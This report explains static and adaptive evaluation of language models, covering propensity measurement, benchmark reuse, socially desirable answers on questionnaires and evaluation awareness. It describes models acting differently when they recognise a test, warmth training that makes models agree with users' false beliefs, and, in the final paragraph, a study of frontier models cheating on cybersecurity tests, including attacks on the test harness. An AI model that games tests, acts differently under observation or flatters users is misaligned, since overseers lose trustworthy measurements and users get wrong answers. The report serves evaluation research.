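# Static versus adaptive evaluation of language models

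## What static and adaptive evaluation are

An evaluation of a language model tests how the model behaves by giving it prompts and scoring its responses. In a static evaluation, the evaluator prepares every prompt before the model answers any. In an adaptive evaluation, at least some prompts depend on the model's earlier answers, as in an oral examination. The choice between them matters most when testing what models tend to do, such as whether they are honest about their errors, because the answer that looks good on such tests is usually easy to guess.

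In this report, the target is the model under test. The auditor, called the interviewer or evaluator agent in some papers, is the person or model that chooses or writes the next prompt in an adaptive evaluation. The judge is the person or model that scores the finished transcript.

These evaluations test chat models, which developers train in two broad stages. In the first, the developer adjusts a neural network on a very large body of text until it assigns high probability to the word that comes next. The resulting model can continue a confession, an advertisement or a half-completed personality questionnaire in whatever voice the text suggests. In the second stage, the model writes responses to prompts, people or other models rate them, and the developer adjusts the network to make highly rated responses more probable. A rater who reads a model's claim that it always admits its errors can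 judge whether the sentence is agreeable, but usually has no record of what the model did when it made an error.

### Capabilities and propensities

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. More exactly, a propensity is how often a model behaves in a given way under stated conditions. One correct proof is strong evidence that a model can prove the theorem, but a single invented citation shows little about how often the model invents them. That rate may also change with the model's instructions. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI, providers should consider not only capabilities but also propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

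The two also call for different mathematics. Test theory commonly models success on a question as

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the test taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. More ability never hurts. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that this shape is wrong for propensities, where too much and too little can both cause failure. They give each question a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and multiply two curves:

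P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and A scales the curve so that it peaks at 1. The paper's example is a system with a bias toward red that must pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100, a slight bias is enough to make the system fail when the blue pot holds $101, but only a strong bias does when the blue pot holds $200. The same system can therefore look biased or unbiased depending on which questions the evaluator included, and a single percentage over a mixed set doesn't show this dependence.

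Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also object that many propensity tests ask the model what it would do, outside any situation where the answer has consequences. This seems to us the more serious problem for a fixed questionnaire, because a model can often give the approved answer just by recognising it, whereas knowing what the examiner wants is not enough to produce a correct proof.

### A test as a rule for choosing prompts

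A test can be written as a rule that picks the next prompt from the conversation so far. Call the prompts p₁, p₂ and so on, and the target's responses r₁, r₂ and so on. After t exchanges the rule π gives

pₜ₊₁ = π(p₁, r₁, …, pₜ, rₜ).

A test is adaptive if at least two possible responses from the target would lead to different next prompts, and static if the target's responses have no effect on the prompts. A test with shuffled questions is still static because the order doesn't depend on the responses. A test is also adaptive if the evaluator ends a chat, rewrites the opening prompt based on what happened and starts again, even though the target can't see the earlier attempt.

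The simplest static test is a fixed set of single questions. For example, Romero and colleagues released a battery of 8,376 items, each with three options, covering 28 propensities from risk aversion to conformity.

A scripted multi-turn conversation looks more like an interview but is still static. MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn tasks, is the standard example. Most of its second turns are general requests, such as changing the format, that would fit almost any first response. A more specific second turn may not fit, as Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLM-as-an-Interviewer*. For instance, asking the target to explain one of the examples in its previous response makes no sense if it gave none.

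Refreshed benchmarks are static within any one run, though people often call them dynamic. Their maintainers periodically replace or rewrite the items, using new material from the web or generated variants, so that a model cannot score well by having seen the questions in training. The new items do not depend on the answers of the model being tested. "Dynamic" can also refer to scoring in which a judge model, rather than an answer key, is used to grade free-text answers. This does not make a test adaptive either, because the rule π covers only the prompts.

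The interview procedure of Kim and colleagues includes both refreshment and adaptive testing. The interviewer model first rewrites benchmark questions and gives all the targets the same rewritten set, which is refreshment. The test becomes adaptive when the interviewer gives feedback on errors in a target's responses and asks follow-up questions about what the target wrote.

### Three ways to adapt

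Adaptive tests differ in how much the auditor may change. The most constrained version selects each question from a calibrated bank, a set of items whose difficulty (or limits l and u) has been estimated beforehand. After each answer, the procedure updates its estimate of θ and selects an item that should be informative near that value. Two targets may receive different items, but all items come from the same bank and the targets' scores are on the same scale.

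An auditor can instead write follow-ups during a conversation. In one of the interviews by Kim and colleagues, the target suggested that a character in a problem might be in a clinical trial, and the interviewer asked what a clinical trial is and why it would require daily hospital visits. The interviewer could not have prepared that question before seeing the target's answer. Auditing agents, which are models that run such conversations with little human help, take this approach further.

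The loosest version of adaptive evaluation revises whole questions or scenarios between attempts. *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina et al., 2025) starts from an ordinary static run. An evaluator agent reads the target model's right and wrong answers and its written reasoning, forms a hypothesis about a weakness, and writes a new question to test it. A separate model checks the question for correctness, difficulty and novelty, and the loop repeats. In the paper's tests of online harassment, the search found framings such as asking the target to play a professional critic or to give examples for use in research.

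Whether a test is adaptive depends on the model being tested as well as the questions. Brown and colleagues found that questions written against one model often transferred to others. Those questions form a static test when they are given unchanged to a second model, no matter how much searching it took to find them.

Adaptive evaluation is older than benchmarks. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with hidden players and tries to tell which is which, choosing the questions freely. Turing compared a version with a single witness to the viva voce, an oral examination that shows whether someone understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his sample dialogue, the interrogator uses each question to test the witness's previous answer. He asks whether "a spring day" would do as well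 as "a summer's day" in the witness's sonnet. The witness objects that it would not scan, so the interrogator suggests "a winter's day", which does. Turing also noted that the witnesses may brag about their charms, strength or heroism, but the interrogator cannot demand a practical demonstration.

### Socially desirable responding

Psychologists encountered the bragging problem in their own questionnaires. People often give answers that make them look good by common standards instead of describing what they do, which is called socially desirable responding. It is hard to detect from a single favourable answer, which may be true. For example, an earlier scale by the psychologist Allen Edwards took its items from a clinical questionnaire, and a student who denied having disturbed sleep might have been trying to make a good impression or might have slept well.

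Crowne and Marlowe (1960), in *A New Scale of Social Desirability Independent of Psychopathology*, got around this by choosing behaviours that the culture approves of but that people rarely live up to. They began with 50 statements, had ten judges mark the desirable answer to each, and kept 47 on which at least nine agreed. They gave these to 76 students and kept the 33 that best separated high scorers from low ones. The desirable answer is "true" for 18 of them and "false" for 15, so agreeing with everything does not produce a high score. Any one desirable answer might be accurate, but someone who gives nearly all of them is claiming to be improbably good. The 120 students in their comparison averaged about 14 out of 33.

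Social desirability scales mix together two tendencies that Paulhus (1984) separated in *Two-component models of socially desirable responding*. Impression management is a deliberate effort to look good to others, and self-deception is a favourable picture of oneself that the person believes. A later questionnaire by Paulhus has items for each, and UBC Sauder's *Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding (BIDR)* gives "I am a completely rational person" as a sample self-deception item. When Paulhus compared anonymous with public conditions, scores rose most in public on the scales most closely tied to impression management.

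Part of this applies to language models without any claim about what they want. An evaluator can check whether a model favours socially approved answers, whether it does so more when the prompt looks like a test, and whether its answers match its behaviour. The second check resembles Paulhus's comparison of anonymous and public conditions, and it relates to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The observable part of impression management is a bias that changes with the apparent audience, while that of self-deception is a flattering self-description that stays the same for every audience but doesn't match the model's behaviour. Either pattern could come from training on text and ratings, without any wish to please.

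The motive is harder to carry over to language models. Crowne (1983), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled that he and Marlowe read desirable answers as a sign of a need for approval, and that they had to show separately that the scale predicted approval-seeking outside the test. A claim that a model seeks approval would need at least as much evidence. The scale's norms do not transfer either. For example, one of the 33 items is about checking the safety of one's car before a long trip, and no rate of doing this would be meaningful for a language model.

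### One test, run two ways

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model admits its own mistakes. The developer gives the model item 16 of the 1960 scale, "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake," 100 times in fresh conversations, and the model answers "true" every time. This result could come from a model that reliably admits mistakes or from one that has learned which answer an assistant is supposed to give. Asking another 100 times would not distinguish them.

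With follow-ups, the auditor first gives the target a problem with a checkable answer, such as totaling a long invoice. The auditor sets harder problems until the target makes an error, then asks how it reached the figure on the faulty line, without saying it is wrong. If the target defends the figure, the auditor shows it the correct sum. The judge then records whether the target admitted the error at the first question, admitted it only when shown the sum, changed the number without comment, or kept defending the original figure.

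Suppose the target admits 52 of 80 real errors, or 65%. This result is more informative than 100 answers of "true", but it needs a control. The auditor should question 80 correct answers in the same way, including a confident but false correction for each. If the target also admits to errors in 30 of those correct answers, some of the 65% reflects a tendency to agree when challenged.

A scripted version could ask "Are you sure?" after every answer. It would cost less to run and be identical for every target, but it could not point to the faulty line. If the developer uses the adaptive version to test a second, stronger model, that model will make its errors on harder invoices, where the mistakes are less obvious even after someone points to the line, so the two admission rates will not be directly comparable.

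## How a fixed question set comes to reward approved answers

Gaming is a rise in a test score without a matching change in the quality the test is meant to measure. It can happen without anyone intending it. Developers may train a model on the test's items, or keep whichever version scores best on them. Training on people's ratings may teach a model to give answers people approve of, so that it scores well even on tests that weren't in its training data. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use. Fresh items help if the model has memorised the old ones, but they do little if it has learned to give the answers people approve of.

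### Training on the items and choosing by score

Published tests are on the web, and language models learn from large amounts of web text, so test items can get into the training data unintentionally. *JudgeAgent* (Shi, Jiang et al., 2025) counts this among the main weaknesses of static benchmarks. It also notes that models now exhaust benchmarks quickly. The best score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge released in 2020, took until 2023 to reach 80%, while the best score on GPQA, released in late 2023, took about a year. This faster progress is weak evidence of contamination, since models also became more capable over those years.

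A developer who keeps the test questions out of training can still fit a model to them by using the scores to decide which version to keep. Every score on a finite test is partly luck, so choosing the highest-scoring version partly selects for luck. Statisticians call the developer's choices adaptive if they depend on earlier scores, even though the test itself is static.

Suppose first that the developer fixes k versions before seeing any scores, and that the test has n items drawn at random from the situations of interest. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound:

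P(some version's score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n).

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n). On a test of 1,000 items, this margin is 4.3 percentage points for one version, 6.4 points for 100 versions and 8.0 points for 10,000. The error grows roughly with √(log k / n), so trying many more versions adds little error.

The bound fails when the developer builds a version using earlier scores. Blum and Hardt describe an attack that shows how badly it can fail. On a test of 1,000 yes/no items with a hidden answer key, the developer submits 100 sheets of random answers and sees each score. About half score above 50% by luck, and those average about 51.3%. The developer keeps them and builds a final sheet from their majority answer to each item. Each kept sheet matches the key slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages.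 The final sheet scores about 57%, though it would do no better than chance on new items.

| Random sheets tried | Expected score of the best single sheet | Expected score of the majority vote | Expected score of either on new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54.0% | 57.1% | 50% |
| 400 | 54.7% | 63.9% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 71.4% | 50% |

The false gain from the vote grows roughly with √(k / n), so keeping it below a given size requires the number of items, n, to grow in proportion to the number of versions, k. For versions fixed in advance, n need only grow with the logarithm of k. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) points out that a single round of adaptation is enough to cause the faster growth, as in the example, where only the last sheet depends on any scores.

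Ordinary data analysis can have the same effect without an attack. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation of an analyst who looks for variables that predict a yes/no label. The data were pure noise, with 10,000 variables and 10,000 examples in each of the training and test sets. The analyst kept variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and passed a threshold, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the reused test set, although its true accuracy was 50%.

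Both groups propose remedies that give the developer less information. Blum and Hardt's Ladder reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a margin, and otherwise repeats that earlier score. Dwork and colleagues' method compares results on the training data and the test set. If the two roughly agree, the developer learns only that they agree. Otherwise, the developer receives the test result with random noise added.

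Retests of real benchmarks found much less damage than the worst case allows. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, collected new images for a test that researchers had reused for years, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 4% to 10%. The newest models lost the least accuracy, whereas they should have lost the most if reuse had caused the fall, because researchers had chosen them after the most rounds of scoring. A follow-up, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), found that the ranking of models hardly changed on new images, and that each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of more than a point on the new one. It attributes the drop in accuracy to slightly harder images.

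Kaggle competitions allow a similar comparison. Teams submit predictions to the website and see a public score, but a separate test set decides the final ranking. Dwork and colleagues wrote in 2014 that such comparisons often show significant overfitting, meaning a fit to the chance features of one set of items. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues checked this across 112 competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The later result deserves more weight because it comes from a systematic comparison, while the earlier remark was based on a few reported cases.

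At least two things could explain why reuse does so little harm in practice. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use the test only to check whether a new version clearly beats the last one are in effect already following the Ladder. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) found that models built for ImageNet agree in their predictions far more than expected from their accuracy. It also proved that such similarity limits overfitting, since many nearly identical models give a developer few separate chances to score well by luck.

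These results are reassuring about reuse itself, but none of the retests involved a chat model or a test of propensities. A model can score well on a propensity test just by knowing the approved answers. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes the general problem that a measure of a quality tends to stop tracking it once people use the measure as a target.

A small calculation shows why more items would not help. Suppose that a version's score is the sum of two independent, normally distributed parts. Q reflects how the model behaves, and G reflects how well it picks out approved answers. If a version scores x points above the average, its expected advantage in behaviour is

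x · Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(G)).

If the standard deviation across versions is 2 points for Q and 4 points for G, the variances are 4 and 16. A version that scores 10 points above the average is then only 2 points better in behaviour, on average. A questionnaire with a million items of this kind would give the same result, because G isn't sampling noise.

### Learning what people approve of

A model that has learned from many ratings that people like candour, modesty and concern for others is in effect prepared for any question whose approved answer expresses these qualities, even a question written during the evaluation. Shi and colleagues claim, without testing it, that models cannot prepare for such new questions, but this is plausible only for the exact wording.

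Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) provide the best evidence here that training a model to adopt an approved manner also changes its other behaviour, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 ChatGPT responses, from 1,617 real conversations with people, to be warmer while keeping their factual content. They then trained GPT-4o and four open models of 8 billion to 70 billion parameters on the rewritten conversations. The training used no items from the later tests.

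Those tests used 500 questions each on general knowledge, common falsehoods and medicine, and 125 on conspiracy theories. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%. Warmth training raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average rise was 7.4 points, lower than the 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract.

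The researchers also added sentences to the questions. When the user expressed sadness, the gap in error rates between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points. When the user stated a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London," warm models had an error rate 11 points higher than the originals. Agreeing with a user's mistaken belief is a form of sycophancy. In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

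Several controls point to warmth as the cause. Three of the models were also trained on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Warm answers were shorter, but error rates still rose by 7.0 points after adjusting for length. Requesting warmth through a system prompt, without further training, had a smaller and less consistent effect in the same direction. The cold version is an imperfect control because, as Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge, the cold and warm rewrites may differ in more than warmth.

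This study bears on gaming less directly than its title might suggest. The warm models scored worse on the factual tests, whereas gaming would have raised their scores. But the training also raised the models' scores on an automatic measure of warmth, and human raters agreed that the new answers were warmer. Scores on MMLU and a mathematics benchmark stayed about the same, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed. A developer who looked only at these measures would have seen a friendlier model with almost no drawbacks.

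The tests that exposed the problem were also static. The researchers wrote the sad remarks and wrong beliefs in advance and paired them with the same questions for every model. The finding therefore supports testing under a wider range of fixed conditions at least as much as it supports asking follow-up questions.

It is also only indirect evidence about ratings, because Ibrahim and colleagues trained on rewritten answers. They suggest that human raters may reward warmth over correctness, or that warmth and honesty often conflict in the human text models learn from, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. It also doesn't show that warmth must have this effect. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training also made models easier to talk into harmful output, which fits poorly with the stable refusals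 in the earlier study. They then rewrote the training conversations so that the users were disagreeable and the assistant stayed warm while calming things down, and report that this made the models less susceptible. At least part of the harm may come from warmth training in which the assistant rarely has to disagree.

Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch, philosophers who study animal minds, describe a more general difficulty in *What Has Feelings?* (2023), their essay on how to tell whether an AI system is sentient. They call it the gaming problem. Researchers look for behavioural markers of sentience in animals, such as a crab tending a wound. The crab has not learned this behaviour from descriptions of pain, but a language model has learned from an enormous record of how people express pain, so it can reproduce the markers whether or not it feels anything.

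Markers that systems can learn from human text are weaker evidence of a quality, though a system that shows them may still have it. Suppose that half of all systems have some quality, and that 90% of systems with it and 10% of systems without it show a marker. Seeing the marker then raises the probability that a system has the quality from 50% to 90%. If training on human text leads 80% of the systems without the quality to show the marker too, seeing it raises the probability only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%.

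Honesty also has markers of this kind, such as admitting an error, saying "I don't know" or volunteering an unflattering fact. But imitation poses a different problem for propensities than for sentience. A system could imitate sentience perfectly and feel nothing, whereas a model that admits its errors in 90% of all relevant cases has that propensity, however it acquired it. The evaluator's concern is whether the model does what it says and whether it behaves the same way outside the test.

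### Behaving differently when the test is recognisable

Consider two models whose developers want to know how often they admit mistakes. Model A does so 90% of the time in every situation. Model B does so 90% of the time when it recognises a test and 50% of the time otherwise. Suppose that B recognises 95% of the items on a fixed test as a test, and takes 5% of real cases for one. Its rates are then

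on the test: 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 50% = 88%
in use: 0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 50% = 52%.

Model A scores 90% both on the test and in use. Model B scores 2 points lower on the test but 38 points lower in use. With 100 items per model, chance alone would often produce a 2-point gap or reverse it. An evaluator would need about 3,800 items per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the 2-point gap at the usual 5% significance level, and would then know only that A is slightly better on the test.

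The test can also rank models in the wrong order. A third model, C, might admit mistakes 85% of the time both on the test and in use. It would score lower than B on the test but do far better than B in use. A developer who kept the highest-scoring version would choose B over C, even with no sampling error.

More generally, let a be the model's rate when it recognises a test and b its rate when it doesn't, and let r be the share of cases it recognises. The gap between test and use is

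(r_test − r_use) · (a − b).

In the example, the gap is 0.90 × 40, or 36 points. The gap is zero if the model behaves the same way in both conditions, even if it recognises every item. It is also zero if the test is no more recognisable than ordinary use. Making the test less recognisable reduces the gap proportionally. If B recognised only half the items, it would score 70% and the gap would be 18 points.

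Model B need not be planning to deceive its developer. Suppose its raters mostly saw tidy, self-contained problems with checkable answers, and rewarded the model for admitting errors on them. In long, untidy conversations, the raters may have missed the errors and rewarded confident answers. Training would then teach the model to be candid about its errors on tidy problems but to sound confident in untidy conversations. Recognition, as the formula uses it, can be as little as responding differently to exam-like wording.

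Evaluators can reduce such differences while keeping fixed prompts. The preprint of the warmth study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), describes turning medical exam questions that began "A 15-year-old boy presents with" into questions about "My brother, a 15-year-old". Evaluators still have to measure whether such rewrites make a test harder to recognise, and to check the assumption that adaptive tests are harder to recognise than fixed ones.

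### Whether the model has simply become good

A developer might reply that the way to make a good model is to train it to give good answers. Children learn to admit mistakes partly because adults praise them for it, and we don't usually consider their honesty fake. If training that rewards a model for admitting errors works, the model should admit them more often and score higher.

The image retests support this reply for capabilities. Researchers spent years choosing models by their ImageNet scores, and the gains carried over in full to new images. The reply could also be right for propensities, and a high score on a fixed questionnaire is no evidence against it. But a model that has only learned the approved answer would get the same score, so other evidence is needed to tell the two cases apart.

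An evaluator can check directly by placing the same situation in a recognisable test and in material that looks like ordinary work. If the disguise lowers recognition to 5%, as in real use, A would still score about 90% and B about 52%. With 100 disguised items per model, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 11 points, so the 38-point gap would be clear. Here 100 disguised items are far more useful than 3,800 recognisable ones. Equal scores on the two versions are harder to interpret, because a model might have recognised the disguised items too. The evaluator needs a separate estimate of recognition before treating equal scores as a sign that the model behaves the same everywhere.

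Disguising the test doesn't help if the evaluator only asks the model to describe itself. A model can sincerely, or at least consistently, state that it admits mistakes in every setting and still fail to admit them. To catch this, the evaluator needs a record of how the model handled actual errors, along with the control for mere agreement, as in the invoice test described earlier.

The evaluator can also test cases in which honesty and approval conflict. Training may have rewarded a model less for admitting an error when the user is delighted with the answer, or has just said that they are having a terrible day, than when the user has politely asked for a check. The warmth study found its largest effects under conditions like these. If the model's rate of admission holds up there, that is real evidence that it has become honest, though only for conditions similar to those tested.

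Often the model will have improved, but by less than its score suggests. Suppose that before its latest training, model B admitted mistakes 30% of the time, both on the test and in use. Training then raised its test score by 58 points, to 88%, and its rate in use by 22 points, to 52%. The model became more honest about its errors, and about 38% of the gain on the test carried over to use. To report that share alongside the score, a developer would have to measure behaviour in realistic conditions both before and after training.

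## Evidence that models give socially desirable answers to questionnaires

The most direct evidence that models lean towards socially desirable answers comes from personality questionnaires, usually ones that measure the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood). Most people would rather score low on neuroticism and high on the other four, so the socially desirable answer to nearly every item is easy to guess.

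### Answers that change when the questionnaire is recognisable

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave a 100-item Big Five questionnaire to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The models rated each item on a five-point scale. The researchers varied how many items a model saw at once and started a new conversation for each batch, so the model never saw its earlier answers. A model that described itself consistently would get the same scores at every batch size.

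GPT-4 did not. When the batch grew from one item to 20, its conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20 and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Across the five traits, the average shift towards the desirable end was 0.82 points, or 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. A person who moved that far would go from average to above about 88% of people. The comparison across models used batches of one and ten, so GPT-4's figure is slightly lower there:

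| Model | Shift towards the desirable end (human standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.48 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.37 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 | 0.18 |

Larger and newer models shifted more, though all eight models tested are now old. Item order and the models' randomness setting made little difference.

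Salecha and colleagues attribute the shift to models recognizing that they are taking a personality survey. Given five random survey items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey over 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. When the researchers told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey and then showed it a single item, its scores moved about as far as they did with five unlabelled items. This second result is stronger evidence for recognition, because adding a label changes the prompt much less than adding more items does.

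A similar experiment with health questionnaires, reported in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026), shows why that distinction matters. O'Malley asked four models to answer as a random member of the public. Each model completed each questionnaire 100 times with every item in a separate call, and 100 times with all the items together. The table gives the mean score when the items were presented separately, then when they were presented together.

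| Questionnaire | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1 | Published human mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | 15.8 → 7.7 | 13.0 → 7.6 | 14.1 → 8.5 | 13.3 → 10.1 | about 3 |
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 17.5 → 5.6 | 13.5 → 7.3 | 14.6 → 8.7 | 13.5 → 11.2 | about 3 |
| Hazardous drinking (AUDIT) | 2.5 → 5.2 | 3.0 → 2.7 | 13.1 → 10.3 | 11.7 → 7.2 | 3.8 |
| Healthy lifestyle (FANTASTIC) | 61.6 → 75.2 | 64.4 → 72.6 | 60.9 → 72.8 | 59.6 → 70.8 | 73.9 |

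In 14 of the 16 comparisons, the scores moved reliably towards the socially desirable end of the scale. Both exceptions concern drinking, where GPT-4o's score hardly changed and GPT-4o mini reported more drinking when it saw the whole questionnaire.

However, 15 of the 16 scores also moved closer to the published human mean. O'Malley includes those means only as a rough guide, since the people surveyed may differ from the person the model is portraying. Still, the pattern suggests an explanation other than social desirability. A model that sees one symptom in isolation may choose a middling answer, and a whole questionnaire of middling answers describes an implausibly ill person. When it sees all the items, it can portray someone more typical. O'Malley raises the possibility of middling answers and notes that it fits the anxiety and depression scores but not the drinking scores, which started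 near the minimum for two models and well above the midpoint for the other two.

The same doubt applies to GPT-4's personality scores, which were all between 2.87 and 3.64 when it saw one item at a time. But larger batches seem to have moved these scores past the human average. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* (2026) gives human means, from a different Big Five questionnaire, of 3.55 for conscientiousness, 3.66 for agreeableness and 3.04 for neuroticism. In batches of 20, GPT-4 scored 4.20, 4.41 and 2.02 on the same traits. The same paper reports similar scores for GPT-5 (4.69, 4.27 and 2.11), so the desirable profile also appears in a newer model than those Salecha and colleagues tested. GPT-5's extraversion, however, was about the same as the human mean.

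### Instructed faking and forced choice

Psychologists often measure how easily people can fake a questionnaire by asking them to do it. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, did this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They wrote 50 personas with known Big Five traits and had each model answer as each persona, first under an instruction to be as honest as possible and then under an instruction to give "a really good impression". For persona i, let Δᵢ be the change in a trait score between the two conditions, with the sign reversed for neuroticism so that a positive change is always a desirable one. The effect size is

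d = mean(Δᵢ) / SD(Δᵢ).

If scores rise by 0.8 on average and the rises have a standard deviation of 0.4, d is 2. If the standard deviation is 1.6 instead, d is 0.5. The measure therefore depends on both the size of the shift and how uniform it is across personas.

When the models rated 60 statements one at a time, all 45 shifts (nine models on five traits) were positive and statistically significant. When Okada and colleagues arranged the same statements in 30 pairs and asked which statement in each pair described the persona better and by how much, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant.

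The two statements in a pair, such as "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", concern different traits but are about equally desirable. To match the statements, the researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the desirability of each one 30 times on a scale from 1 to 9. Both example statements scored 9.00, and the largest gap in any pair was 0.18. As a check, the two models also rated 100 adjectives that humans had already rated, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.95.

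A respondent trying to look good has no reason to prefer either statement, so the choice should depend on the persona. Counting choices would not give usable trait scores, because every respondent has the same number of choices to distribute. Okada and colleagues instead assume that each statement has a pull on the respondent equal to a·θ, where θ is the trait and a is how strongly the statement reflects it. The answer depends on the difference between the right and left statements:

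η = (a_R · θ_R − a_L · θ_L) / √2.

In the example, θ_L is agreeableness and θ_R is calmness, or neuroticism reversed. If the two values of a are equal, adding the same amount to both traits leaves η unchanged. All 30 pairs have this structure, since each contains two statements from the desirable ends of their traits or two from the undesirable ends. A respondent's answers will therefore stay nearly the same if every desirable trait rises equally, whether the respondent is exaggerating or has really improved.

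The format therefore removes part of the faking effect by construction, because it discards most of the information about how good the respondent is overall and keeps information about which traits are stronger than others. The remaining information does reflect the personas' traits. Under honest instructions, most of the correlations between estimated and assigned traits stayed at 0.50 or higher. They were often higher with ratings, though some of that difference may come from having 30 answers instead of 60. Having fewer answers may also make the shifts noisier, which would lower d even if the average shift stayed the same.

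The experiment also can't show that models fake their answers when nobody asks them to, because a model that makes a good impression on request is following instructions. Okada and colleagues describe the condition as a stress test. The evidence for unprompted shifts is still the kind that Salecha and colleagues collected.

### What models say and what they do

A flattering self-description matters less if it is accurate. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared the questionnaire scores of 12 chat models with their behaviour on tasks adapted from psychology. These included a card game that measures risk-taking and a sycophancy test in which the model answers moral dilemmas, then sees each one again with a user's opposing opinion. The sycophancy score depends on whether the model changes its answers.

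About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that human studies predict, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Prompting models to adopt an agreeable persona sharply raised their self-rated agreeableness but did not measurably change their sycophancy.

One possible reason is that broad traits predict specific acts poorly. Even in people, the correlation rarely exceeds 0.20, as Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They wrote questions about the task itself, such as "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully," and tested 11 models. They varied each model's randomness setting, random seed and system prompt, and checked whether settings that produced stronger statements also produced more of the behaviour.

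Within one conversation, the correlation between answers to the most relevant questions and behaviour was 0.67 for honesty (measured through the confidence that models stated in factual answers), 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for risk-taking. The best Big Five correlations on these tasks were 0.06 to 0.07. When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation for honesty fell only to 0.53, but the correlation for sycophancy fell to −0.07. The models' answers about sycophancy were fairly stable from one conversation to the other, with a correlation of 0.59, but their sycophantic behaviour was not, with a correlation of −0.02. Apparently, this behaviour had matched their answers only because the answers were still in the context.

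On a test of implicit bias, a model gave more stereotyped responses in settings where it stated a stronger intention to avoid bias. The correlation between stated intention and behavior was negative in both arrangements, at −0.59 and −0.66. When the conversations were separate, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation across all the tasks combined.

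These correlations do not measure exaggeration, because a model that overstated its honesty by the same amount in every setting could still have a correlation of 1. Checking whether a model is as honest as it claims requires a record of what it did, as in the invoice test.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had such records when it asked models about rule-breaking in July 2026. In its cybersecurity tests, a model must find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system while following stated rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any prohibited or out-of-scope shortcut as cheating, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the system that runs the test. All five models tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude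 Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. An automated monitor counted the cases and may have missed some.

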